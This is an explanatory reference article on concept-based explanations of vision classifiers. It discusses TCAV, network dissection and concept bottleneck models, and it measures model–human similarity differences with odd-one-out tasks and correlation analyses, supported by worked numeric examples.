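# Explaining vision models in human concepts when the models judge similarity differently

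## Concepts, similarity and what a sound explanation requires

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in categories that people can understand, such as "striped" or "wheel", rather than in pixels or the model's learned numerical weights. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which take in a photograph and return the name of a category. The field's standard example comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which measured how far a classifier's answer "zebra" depends on stripes. *FastCAV* (2025), which offers a more efficient version of the same calculation, again finds that "striped" influences the class zebra.

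Between the photograph and the answer, the classifier turns the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand of them. This list is the picture's *embedding*, and researchers treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The classifier also holds a list of the same length, a vector, for every category it can return. To score a category it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products; a further step converts the scores into probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, write f(x) for the embedding of picture x and g(y) for the vector of category y, so that

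p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the categories y′. Both sets of numbers come from training. Before it starts, people go through a large collection of photographs and assign a category to each. Such an assignment is an *annotator label*, and training adjusts the model until most of the probability for each photograph falls on the category that the annotator chose.

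A model that has a "zebra" category may have no "striped" category, so a researcher who wants to explain the model in terms of stripes has to supply that concept. Kim and colleagues collect photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs, run both through the trained model, and look for a direction in its internal space that separates the striped ones from the rest. Then they check whether a small step in that direction raises the zebra score of zebra photographs. The labelled images used to connect a model's internal activity with a word are called a *probe set*. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the probe set is typically a different collection from the one that trained the model, and that researchers have mostly picked collections that already had concept labels. The link between the word and the model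 depends entirely on these pictures, so if every striped photograph in the set happens to show an animal, the direction may have as much to do with hide as with stripes.

A reader of the finished explanation sees only the word "striped" and supplies its meaning from ordinary life. This works because "striped" is a *shared concept* (philosophers also say "public concept"), a category that people in a community can apply, name and correct one another about. The literature on explanation uses "concept" much more loosely. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) distinguish four kinds: attributes that people define, clusters of samples that a network forms by itself, typical examples or parts of them, and fragments of text that describe a class. Only the first comes close to a shared concept. The possibility of correction is the most important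 part of the definition. Other speakers can correct someone who calls a leopard striped, and the word "striped" in an explanation can be wrong in the same way. The label "concept 17", which a researcher might give to a cluster, has no ordinary use against which anyone could correct it.

### Category labels and similarity judgements

People can put an image into a category ("This is a zebra") or compare images without categorizing them ("This zebra is more like that horse than like that tiger"). Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, call the first a hard label and treat the second as the answer to a question of the form "Is x closer to y than to z?" Enough such answers describe a *similarity structure*, the pattern of which items count as close to which others. Psychologists often measure people's similarity structure with an odd-one-out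 task, in which a person picks the least similar of three images. A model also has a similarity structure, because the distances between its embeddings show which of two images is closer to a third.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that one widely used type of classifier places photographs of lizards close to photographs of some plants and fruits because they share texture, colour or background. Most people would group lizards with other animals. The label "lizard" does not prevent the model's arrangement, because it contains no information about what lizards resemble.

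Sucholutsky and colleagues give a formula for how many similarity comparisons hard labels fix. With n photographs spread evenly over k categories, the labels fix n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k) comparisons. For 1,000 photographs in ten categories, that is 909,000 of roughly 514 million possible comparisons among the photographs and category centres, or less than 0.2%. Every comparison the labels fix involves a category centre, so none compares three photographs with one another. This deliberately naive count ignores what a learner could infer by combining answers, and the same paper gives theoretical grounds for relying on hard labels when there are very many of them.

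Correct labels don't determine the distances between embeddings, as a small example shows. In a model whose embeddings have two numbers, a photograph of a zebra might lie at (1, 1), a horse at (3, 1) and a tiger at (1, 4). The zebra is then 2 units from the horse and 3 from the tiger. If we double the first number in every embedding and halve the first number in every category vector, the product f(x) · g(y) stays the same for every image and category, and so do all the probabilities. But the zebra is now 4 units from the horse and still 3 from the tiger, so its nearest neighbour has changed from the horse to the tiger. Nielsen and colleagues state the general rule that the embeddings of two models with identical probabilities for all inputs can differ by any invertible linear transformation, and in no other way if the embeddings and category vectors fill the whole space.

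Training stops at nearly correct predictions, though, which leaves much more room for models to differ. The clusters of images in a trained model can trade places if each category's vector moves with its images. If the vectors are long and every image points clearly towards its own, the model still gives almost all the probability to the right category. Which clusters are neighbours affects only the small remainder. Nielsen and colleagues use this construction to prove that two models can both bring their classification loss (the quantity that training reduces) arbitrarily close to zero while no linear transformation turns the embeddings of one into those of the other. Zebras might be next to horses in the first model and next to fire engines in the second, with almost no difference in the models' predictions.

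Long training can also make categories more equally different from one another. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) presents evidence that the average embeddings of the categories, measured from their common centre, approach equal angles with one another. At that limit, the zebra category is no nearer to the horse category than to the fire engine category. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the effect requires that the number of categories be at most the number of embedding dimensions plus one, that each category have the same number of examples, and that the labels be free of noise. Many real image collections will meet these conditions only in part.

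The choice of training labels influences a model's similarity structure but doesn't guarantee that it resembles the human one. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on as few as eight very broad categories, mostly derived from the embeddings of other networks. These networks came closer to human similarity judgements than networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories.

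A mismatch in similarity may or may not damage an explanation, as the two constructions above show. In the example with doubled numbers, any straight line that separated striped from unstriped images before the change has an exact counterpart afterwards, found by halving one of its coefficients, so "striped" is as easy to read off as before even though the zebra has new neighbours. When clusters are traded, however, striped things that lay on one side of a line may end up scattered, and a word that picked out a region of the first space may not pick out any simple region of the second. A difference in similarity is therefore a reason to check an explanation, but it is not enough to refute it.

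### Match, use and transfer

This reference uses its own criteria for the check throughout. An explanation is *sound* if it meets three conditions: match, use and transfer. Each condition holds to a degree and over some range of images, so "striped" might be a sound explanation for daylight photographs but a poor one for line drawings.

Match requires the label to apply where the internal pattern is active. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a scene classifier in which a standard naming method labeled the same unit "pool-table" with one set of probe pictures and "horse" with another. A label that depends so heavily on the choice of pictures is not a reliable guide to when the unit is active.

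For a model to use a pattern, the pattern must contribute to the output. Suppose a researcher finds a direction v in the embedding space that perfectly separates grassy photographs from bare ones. Moving an embedding one unit along v changes the score of category y by v · g(y). If that product is zero for every category, the direction has no effect on any answer. The explanation "zebra, because grassy" would then be false of this model, even if its zebra photographs contain a lot of grass and the word matches the pattern well. Kim and colleagues also caution that finding a direction proves little, because a random set of images will also yield one.

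For an explanation to transfer, a reader who takes the concept word in its ordinary sense should be able to predict what the model will do with new images. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) reports that a classifier still tended to label an image "zebra" when it showed only scraps of zebra skin pasted at random onto a blank background. The stripes evidently contributed to that label. Yet a reader who is told "zebra, because striped" will normally imagine the stripes on an animal, and will predict that the model won't label a few loose patches "zebra". A more literal reader could predict the result correctly, but would then have reason to expect the model to label a striped deckchair "zebra" too.

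Transfer is the condition most affected by differences in how people and models judge similarity. A label can match a pattern on a fixed probe set however the model arranges other images, because the researcher only has to sort the pictures in that set. Readers, however, extend a word to unfamiliar cases by their likeness to familiar ones. If the model ranks likeness differently, the mismatch will show up in those new cases.

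Earlier lists of requirements overlap with this one. Ghorbani and colleagues ask that a concept be meaningful to people, that its examples look alike, and that it be important for the prediction. Importance corresponds roughly to use. Their list, which they offer as a starting point, doesn't require readers to predict anything. Other researchers ask that an explanation be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the computation the model performs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models, proposes a practical test of this, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is close to transfer, but faithfulness and transfer are still worth separating because an explanation can reflect the computation accurately in words that mislead readers. Researchers also can't assume that readers will notice.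 In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants seemed indifferent to whether a concept-based explanation indicated that the model had included the background of a scene in its decision.

### Explaining a model and crediting it with a concept

A coin-sorting machine drops a coin into the wide slot because the coin is large. This explanation is true and lets anyone predict where the machine will drop the next coin, but it doesn't require the machine to have a concept of size. Similarly, it can be sound to explain that a classifier labelled an image "zebra" because the animal is striped. This means that a pattern people can truthfully call "striped" helps produce the label, whether or not the classifier has the concept.

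To say that a network possesses a concept is a further claim, and what it requires depends on one's theory of concepts. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses an undemanding theory that ties concepts to abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. He separates a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes connections such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A network shows that it grasps an extension by being active in the right cases. Räz also sees evidence that networks acquire some of the connections, for instance by using fur, paws and heads to classify both cats and dogs. But the methods for detecting either rely on limited sets of examples, which fit more than one meaning. He suggests that where people see an aeroplane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube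 with horizontal bars.

That worry also applies to the modest claim, since "aeroplane" and "shiny tube" are competing labels for the same pattern. Here, however, a photograph of a steel pipe with bars across it would separate the two labels, and testing for transfer requires new cases of this kind. A later section discusses the philosophical dispute over whether a model and a person can have the same concept while ordering images differently, but an explanation can be tested against the three conditions without settling that dispute.

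These problems are hardest in face recognition. A typical system compares the embeddings of two photographs and declares a match if they are close enough together. Because this distance decides the answer, a difference between the model's similarity structure and the human one directly affects the result, whereas the zebra classifier could keep giving the same answers even if the order of neighbours changed. The annotators' labels record only which photographs show the same person, not which strangers look alike. The vocabulary is also limited. Every image shows a face with the same nameable parts in nearly the same places, so a phrase like "wide nose" has to distinguish people by degree, and annotators can disagree about where "wide" begins. People often recognise a friend without being able to list what distinguishes her from her sister. A critic of shared concepts can therefore argue that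 "wide nose" is at best loosely correlated with the distance between two embeddings, and that explaining a face match in such words would fail on match, use and transfer.

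## Measuring how far vision models' similarity judgements differ from people's

Researchers mostly compare a model's similarity structure with the human one using either individual choices in the odd-one-out task or whole tables of distances. The same model can get quite different results on the two measurements.

### Scoring a model on the odd-one-out task

An image classifier can't follow an instruction to pick the least similar of three images, so researchers calculate its choice from its embeddings. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, start with the similarity of each of the three pairs,

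S_ij = (x_i · x_j) / (|x_i| |x_j|),

where x_i is the embedding of image i and |x_i| is its length. This quantity, the cosine similarity, equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, however long they are. The pair with the highest value counts as the model's most similar pair, and the remaining image is its odd one out.

In the earlier example, the zebra, horse and tiger are at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 4). The cosine similarity is 0.89 for zebra and horse, 0.86 for zebra and tiger, and 0.54 for horse and tiger, so the tiger is the odd one out. If we rescale the space as before, but double the second number in each embedding instead of the first, the similarity rises to 0.94 for zebra and tiger and falls to 0.87 for zebra and horse, so the horse becomes the odd one out. Two classifiers that agree about every photograph can therefore get different scores on this task.

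The score is the share of triplets in which the model's choice matches a person's, so guessing gives one third. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a dataset that the psychologist Martin Hebart and his colleagues published in 2020. It contains 1.46 million choices by 5,301 online workers about photographs of 1,854 kinds of nameable object. The highest possible score is well below 100% because people disagree with one another. Some triplets have an obvious answer, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but others don't, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 15 out of 25 people pick the knife, a predictor that always picks the most popular answer will be right only 60% of the time. Hebart's group collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated the highest possible score at 67.2%, give or take a percentage point. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing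 and the highest possible score.

### Correlating two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis uses every pair in a set of images at once. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, describe the steps. Researchers obtain people's judgements for all the pairs, calculate the model's distances for the same pairs, and correlate the two lists. If h_p is people's distance for pair p, m_p is the model's, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages, the correlation is

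r = Σ(h_p − h̄)(m_p − m̄) / √(Σ(h_p − h̄)² × Σ(m_p − m̄)²).

The correlation between the model's distances and people's judgements runs from −1 to 1. Many papers report its square, R², which is the share of the variation in people's judgements that the model's distances account for.

This example uses four images: a zebra, a horse, a tiger and a striped deckchair. The distances below are invented, and the model they describe gives a lot of weight to stripes.

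| Pair | People | Model | People minus average (6) | Model minus average (5) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra, horse | 2 | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| zebra, tiger | 4 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| zebra, deckchair | 9 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| horse, tiger | 4 | 6 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| horse, deckchair | 9 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| tiger, deckchair | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 10. The squared differences add up to 46 for people and 20 for the model, so r = 10/√(46 × 20), or about 0.33, and R² is about 0.11.

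The same distances also give odd-one-out choices. Four images form four triplets, and people would pick the deckchair in the three that contain it and the tiger in the fourth. The model picks the deckchair only when it appears with the zebra and tiger, and picks the horse in the other three triplets. It therefore agrees with people on 25% of the triplets, which is worse than guessing, even though the correlation is positive. The horse and deckchair raise the correlation because they are far apart for both people and the model, whereas an odd-one-out choice depends only on which pair is closest.

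### Results for photographs of objects

*Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018) reports one of the first detailed comparisons of networks' similarity judgements with people's. Ten people rated the similarity of every pair of photographs within six sets of 120 (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set) from 0 to 10, giving 428,400 ratings. Of the networks tested, the image classifier VGG came closest to the ratings in every set, with an R² of 0.58 for animals but only 0.19 for furniture. Disagreement among raters explains part of the shortfall, since the reliability of the ratings was 0.90 for animals and 0.65 for furniture, but a large gap remains for both. Sorting the animals into a tree by similarity produced familiar taxonomic groups from the human ratings but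 not from the network's embeddings.

These values depend heavily on how researchers calculate the model's similarities. Bavaresco and colleagues used the same photographs and ratings with VGG-19, a version of the same network, and got an R² of 0.34 for animals and 0.07 for furniture. Peterson and colleagues multiplied standardised embeddings together, while Bavaresco and colleagues correlated one embedding with another. Figures for agreement with people can therefore be compared across papers only if the papers calculate the model's similarities in the same way.

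Comparisons between models are more informative when the models are all measured the same way. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored a wide range of networks on the odd-one-out task and found almost no relation between that score and accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification (r = 0.099). Networks with more parameters did not score higher. Networks trained with the same objective scored about the same even when their architectures differed, but networks with the same architecture varied substantially when their objectives differed. Models trained on images paired with text, or on very large and varied collections, came closer to people's judgements than models trained on ImageNet alone.

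That last result is clearest after correcting the models' similarity judgements to fit people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a matrix W so that the products (Wx_i) · (Wx_j) best predicted human choices about some of the objects, then tested it on the others. With this correction, the best models scored between 60% and 61.5%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. These models' training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but their scores differed little, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more data would not close the gap.

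The success of a linear correction is encouraging for concept-based explanation. If the matrix is invertible, "striped" is as easy to read off after the correction as before it, as in the earlier example of doubled numbers. To that extent, the models already have the information that people use but weight it differently. Relations among animals and among foods were easy to recover, but those among sports equipment or royal objects were not, especially from models trained on ImageNet, so there is less support for explanations that use concepts from the second group.

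### What lies behind the choices

A score doesn't show why a model chose as it did. To investigate this, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, treated a network like a participant in a psychology experiment. They took 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices and calculated 20 million choices from VGG-16, another version of VGG, for photographs of the same 1,854 kinds of object. They then fitted a short list of numbers to each image, one per dimension, to predict the choices. No number could be negative, and the fitting pushed most of them to zero, so only a few dimensions described each image. The human choices required 68 dimensions and the network's 70.

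Two raters who did not know which dimensions came from people then judged what each was about. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, which means they concerned what a thing is or what it is for, such as food. Far more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as roundness or greenness, or a mix of visual and semantic. A check that used text instead of raters gave a similar pattern. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions, though CLIP, which learns from images with captions, did so less strongly.

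The overall correlation between the human and network similarity tables was 0.55, and some pairs of dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80. But even closely matched dimensions differed on inspection. One network dimension seemed to represent animals, yet it had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages and mesh. Heat maps and computer-generated images had seemed to confirm the network dimensions' labels, and the difference became clear only in the comparison with people. Someone who checked the label "animal" against only the highest-scoring pictures would wrongly conclude that it met the match condition. Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets in which the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions, so an odd-one-out score can overstate how much a model and people have in common.

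Mahner and colleagues point out that people may rely on visual properties when they recognise an object, even if they think about its kind or use when asked what it resembles. The comparison concerns judgements of resemblance, not recognition, so it doesn't show that people see by meaning and networks by appearance.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI vision still relies heavily on texture where people rely on shape, even though AI systems have grown dramatically in size. Yet VGG-16 had dimensions for round, boxy and tubular things, so a network can represent simple shapes whether or not they determine its answers. Removing the preference for texture would also leave some of the divergence in place. A model that grouped things strictly by shape would put an orange with a football, while many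 people would put it with a banana. *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes this difficulty with things that are related in meaning but look different, and announces a training method meant to reduce it.

A broader survey suggests that the divergence extends beyond a few old networks. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) analysed 162 vision models, most of them from a collection assembled for a 2024 study. They reduced each model's similarity table to 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension appeared in the other models. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Both halves scored far below the 60% reported earlier, but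 the results don't conflict, because each score uses only half of a model's 50 dimensions and involves no fitting to human choices.

People could interpret the widely shared dimensions most easily. But the idiosyncratic dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure. Models that converge on some human-like distinctions may therefore still arrange images according to many others that people do not make. Neither better classifiers nor larger models had more of the shared dimensions.

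### Whether people have a single similarity structure

These measurements all compare models with a human standard, and Nelson Goodman's 1972 argument about similarity is an objection to any such standard. He argued that calling two things similar means nothing until one specifies the respect in which they are similar. An orange resembles a football in shape and a banana in being a fruit, but there may be no correct answer to which it resembles more overall. On this view, the claim that a model diverges from people is incomplete until it specifies the respect in which similarity is being judged.

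In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky presented evidence against a related assumption, that similarity is a distance in a space. He argued that people's judgements are asymmetric and depend on context (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026, *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*). Someone might, for example, find a zebra more like a horse than a horse like a zebra. A single table of distances can't record this asymmetry, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. The odd-one-out task doesn't measure direction either, so both standard measurements leave out asymmetry before the comparison with a model begins.

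Born and colleagues tested the effect of context on a large scale. One of their examples is a triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With no other information, a model that ignores context picks the dog, since the other two are vehicles. When a picture of a deer accompanies the triplet, the human answer is the canoe, because the dog and the cart both show animals. To capture this, Born and colleagues replaced the fixed similarity of two embeddings with

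s(i, j | c) = x_i · A_c x_j,

where A_c is a matrix that a small network calculates from the context image c. The matrix gives more weight to some directions in the space and less to others, so the deer can bring the cart closer to the dog. They fitted this version and a version without context to about a million human trials. In six models, three of which had already had training to make them more human-like, context raised the odd-one-out score by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. For SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, it rose from 58.2% to 68.2%.

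The data support a slightly weaker conclusion than these numbers suggest, because the participants didn't perform an odd-one-out task. They saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned these answers into triplets by assuming, as they acknowledge, that the two chosen pictures were also more like each other than like the rejected ones. But a person could pick the dog and the cart as the best matches for the deer without thinking the dog and the cart much alike. The experiment still shows that a single fixed set of distances predicts such choices less well than distances that change with the context.

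People also seem to judge similarity by different properties for different kinds of things. For each of Peterson's sets, Bavaresco and colleagues searched the 4,096 numbers in VGG-19's embeddings for the subset that best reproduced the human ratings.

| Image set | R² with all 4,096 numbers | R² with the selected numbers | How many selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.34 | 0.60 | 869 |
| Transportation | 0.29 | 0.48 | 743 |
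| Fruits | 0.08 | 0.19 | 626 |
| Furniture | 0.07 | 0.19 | 703 |
| Vegetables | 0.10 | 0.22 | 543 |
| Mixed | 0.19 | 0.49 | 928 |

The improvements are somewhat inflated because Bavaresco and colleagues selected the numbers and measured the fit on the same ratings, although they cite earlier work in which the method also succeeded on new data. The low overlap between the selections is more informative. Leaving aside the mixed set, only one of the 4,096 numbers appeared in all five selections, and about 1,500 appeared in none. The selections for fruits and vegetables overlapped most. Even within a category, close and distant comparisons tended to draw on different numbers. For instance, comparing a gorilla with another primate might depend on hair and faces, while comparing it with a zebra might depend on general body form.

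### Agreement within a fixed task

The best reply to Goodman is to accept his point and supply the missing respect through the design of the task. Within the odd-one-out task, the similarity of two images has an exact meaning. The 2025 study by Mahner and colleagues defines it as the probability that people will put the two together, across the different third images that might accompany them. For a set of n images, this is

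s(i, j) = (1/(n − 2)) Σ p(i and j go together | i, j, k),

where the sum runs over every other image k. Each third image provides a context and so suggests a respect, and the formula averages over them. "The model diverges from people" then means that its choices differ from those of a certain group of people, who followed certain instructions about a certain collection of images, by more than those people differ from one another.

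People answered fairly consistently, although nobody told them what to compare. The ceiling of 67% is twice the rate for guessing. Muttenthaler and colleagues also report that a single set of dimensions fitted to the human choices, with no adjustment for context, predicts about 64% of them, which is about nine tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. For this task, people therefore have something close to a common similarity structure. This structure also carries over to other tasks to some extent. The correction that Muttenthaler and colleagues learned from odd-one-out choices brought models closer to people in two other experiments, in which participants arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay near each other.

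Pooling thousands of people's judgements treats every disagreement among them as noise. If one group consistently sorted objects by use and another by material, a model that matched either group perfectly would still get a mediocre score. Results for one collection of images may also not hold for another. The 1,854 objects are mostly of very different kinds, but Peterson's sets of fruits and furniture show how much agreement between models and people can drop within a single kind. Faces are also a single kind, so researchers have to measure the divergence for them separately.

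Goodman's argument also implies that a low agreement score need not undermine an explanation. The word "striped" specifies one respect in which things are similar. A reader can understand that a classifier called something a zebra because it was striped, even if the model's overall similarity judgements about zebras differ from the reader's. In the invented table above, the model's correlation with people is only 0.33, but its three striped things lie 2 to 5 units apart and the horse lies 5 to 8 units from each of them, so "striped" describes the arrangement rather well. To test the word on a real model, a researcher would have to ask both the model and people which of two pictures is more striped, and compare the answers on pictures that are in neither the probe set nor the reader's usual examples.

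## Explaining a model with labels chosen in advance

To determine which of two pictures a model represents as more striped, researchers first need to find something inside the model that the word "striped" could describe. Three widely used methods start with a list of words chosen in advance. Network dissection matches each word with a single unit of the network, concept activation vectors match it with a direction in the embedding space, and concept bottleneck models build the words in during training.

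### Network dissection

An image classifier is made up of many small calculating elements called units. In the networks discussed here, each unit turns a picture into a coarse grid of numbers, one for each part of the picture. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared these grids with the labels on a large collection of photographs. The labels cover 1,197 concepts, such as horse, wheel and wooden surface, and show which pixels belong to each.

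They first set a threshold for each unit, which its numbers exceed at only 0.5% of the positions in the whole collection. Then they enlarged the grid to the size of the photograph and counted every pixel above the threshold as active. If M_k(x) is the set of pixels in picture x where unit k is active, and L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

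where the sums run over the pictures. This "intersection over union" is 1 if the active and labelled regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The unit gets the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, 52 of which show horses, and the collection contains 1,200 horse pixels. The intersection is 52 pixels and the union is 1,248, so the score is about 0.042. The unit therefore counts as a horse detector, although almost half of its active pixels show something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method for this reason. Even in the network that Bau and colleagues found most interpretable, only a small fraction of units scored above 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

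The procedure is partly responsible for the low scores. A unit that is active on 0.5% of pixels can't score more than about 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if it is never active on anything else. A low score therefore can't distinguish a unit that picks out only the most typical parts of horses from one that often picks out something else. Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. For the last of the five layers they checked in AlexNet, an early classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

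### Concept activation vectors

A concept may be spread over many units, so that no single unit matches it well. Kim and colleagues' method, which produced the zebra example, uses a direction instead. One layer of the network calculates a set of numbers, a(x), for each picture x. A linear classifier trained on these numbers separates the striped pictures from the random ones with a flat boundary, w · a = b. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, and scaling it to length 1 gives the concept activation vector v.

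The next step measures how the score of a category changes along v. If s_y(a) is the score that the rest of the network calculates for category y from the layer's numbers, the sensitivity for picture x is

S(x) = ∇s_y(a(x)) · v,

where ∇s_y lists how fast the score rises with each number in the layer. Kim and colleagues calculate S for every zebra photograph and report the share for which it is positive. A result of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score of 90% of the zebra photographs. Because the method counts only signs, a concept with a tiny effect can still get a perfect result.

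In the last layer, ∇s_y is the category vector g(y), so S is the product v · g(y) from the first section. This product is the same for every picture, so the share can only be 0 or 1. In earlier layers, the effect of a step depends on the picture.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if the results differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed "dotted", which had seemed important for identifying zebras in one layer.

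They also tested the method in a case where they could roughly establish what the networks relied on. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word written at the bottom. The word was usually the right name in some training sets and often a random word in others. They then tested each network on photographs without words, where a network that relied on the words would do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, some relied on the picture and others on the word, and the concept scores closely followed these differences. This supports using the method to test whether a network uses a concept, although three categories and four networks are a small sample.

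### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid the search by training the model to predict the chosen concepts first and to calculate its answer from those predictions alone:

ĉ = q(x), ŷ = r(ĉ).

A function q turns a picture x into a list of predicted concepts ĉ, and a second function r turns that list into an answer ŷ. One such model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Another identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

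Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, r learns from the annotators' concept labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the predictions of an already trained q. In the joint version, both parts learn together by minimising

Σ [ loss(r(q(x)), y) + λ Σ_j loss(q_j(x), c_j) ],

where y is the correct answer, c_j is the annotator label for concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the final answer.

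| Model | X-ray grading, typical error on a scale of 0 to 3 | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The standard network has no concept layer, so Koh and colleagues got its figure for attributes by training linear classifiers on its activations after the network itself was trained. The bottleneck reduces accuracy on birds but not on X-rays.

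This design largely ensures that the model uses the concepts, because the picture can affect the answer only through the concept predictions. It also lets a user change a prediction and see the effect on the answer. Replacing just two of the predicted concepts with radiologists' values cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Match is less secure, because a concept prediction is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. If the model gives "black wings" a value of 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another, r can use the difference to tell them apart, although a reader would take both values to mean that the wings are black. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats this *leakage* of extra information as an established weakness of the original design and lists several later variants. Consistent with this, Koh and colleagues found that when they made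 λ very small in the X-ray model, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse. The second part of the model had evidently learned to use numbers that no longer represented the labelled concepts.

The bird labels create a further problem. Koh and colleagues found the original annotations noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings, even if its wings were out of view. A network could then predict "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow from its beak. The explanation "a crow, because of its black wings" would be wrong, because the network would have inferred the black wings from the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examines which parts of the input drive such predictions and reports that the concepts did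 not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

There is also evidence for the method. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. The standard network got the species wrong 63% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to many species sharing a concept such as wing colour, which therefore appears against many backgrounds in training. But the bottleneck models got about 7% of attributes wrong, twice as many as on the original photographs, so their concept predictions depended on the background too.

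### Different distances with the same readout

All three methods would be in trouble if a label could fit a model only when the model judged similarity as people do. An example with three photographs of mugs shows that this isn't so. Mug A is plain and stands on a white background, mug B is plain on green, and mug C is striped on white. The first coordinate records stripes and the second records the background:

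A = (0, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 0).

Let dx be the difference between two photographs in the first coordinate, stripes, and dy the difference in the second, background. Suppose that people give more weight to stripes, so their squared distance is 4dx² + dy², while the model gives more weight to the background, so its squared distance is dx² + 4dy².

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 4 |
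| A and C | 4 | 1 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 |

People find the two plain mugs closest and pick C as the odd one out. The model places the two mugs on white closest together and picks B, so their agreement on this triplet is zero. Yet a linear separator can separate striped from plain perfectly in both spaces, because the line x = ½ puts the striped mug on one side and both plain mugs on the other.

The same holds for embeddings of any length. Let M be a matrix that has an inverse, and replace every embedding z with z′ = Mz. If w · z was a linear readout of some concept, then w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw gives

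w′ · z′ = w · z

for every image, so no information is lost. The squared distance between two images, however, changes from |z₁ − z₂|² to |M(z₁ − z₂)|², which is the same for all pairs only if M is a rotation or a reflection. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, notes that invertible linear maps generally preserve neither angles nor distances. According to *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023), two models whose embeddings differ by such a map will do equally well at any task that uses a linear readout, on any data.

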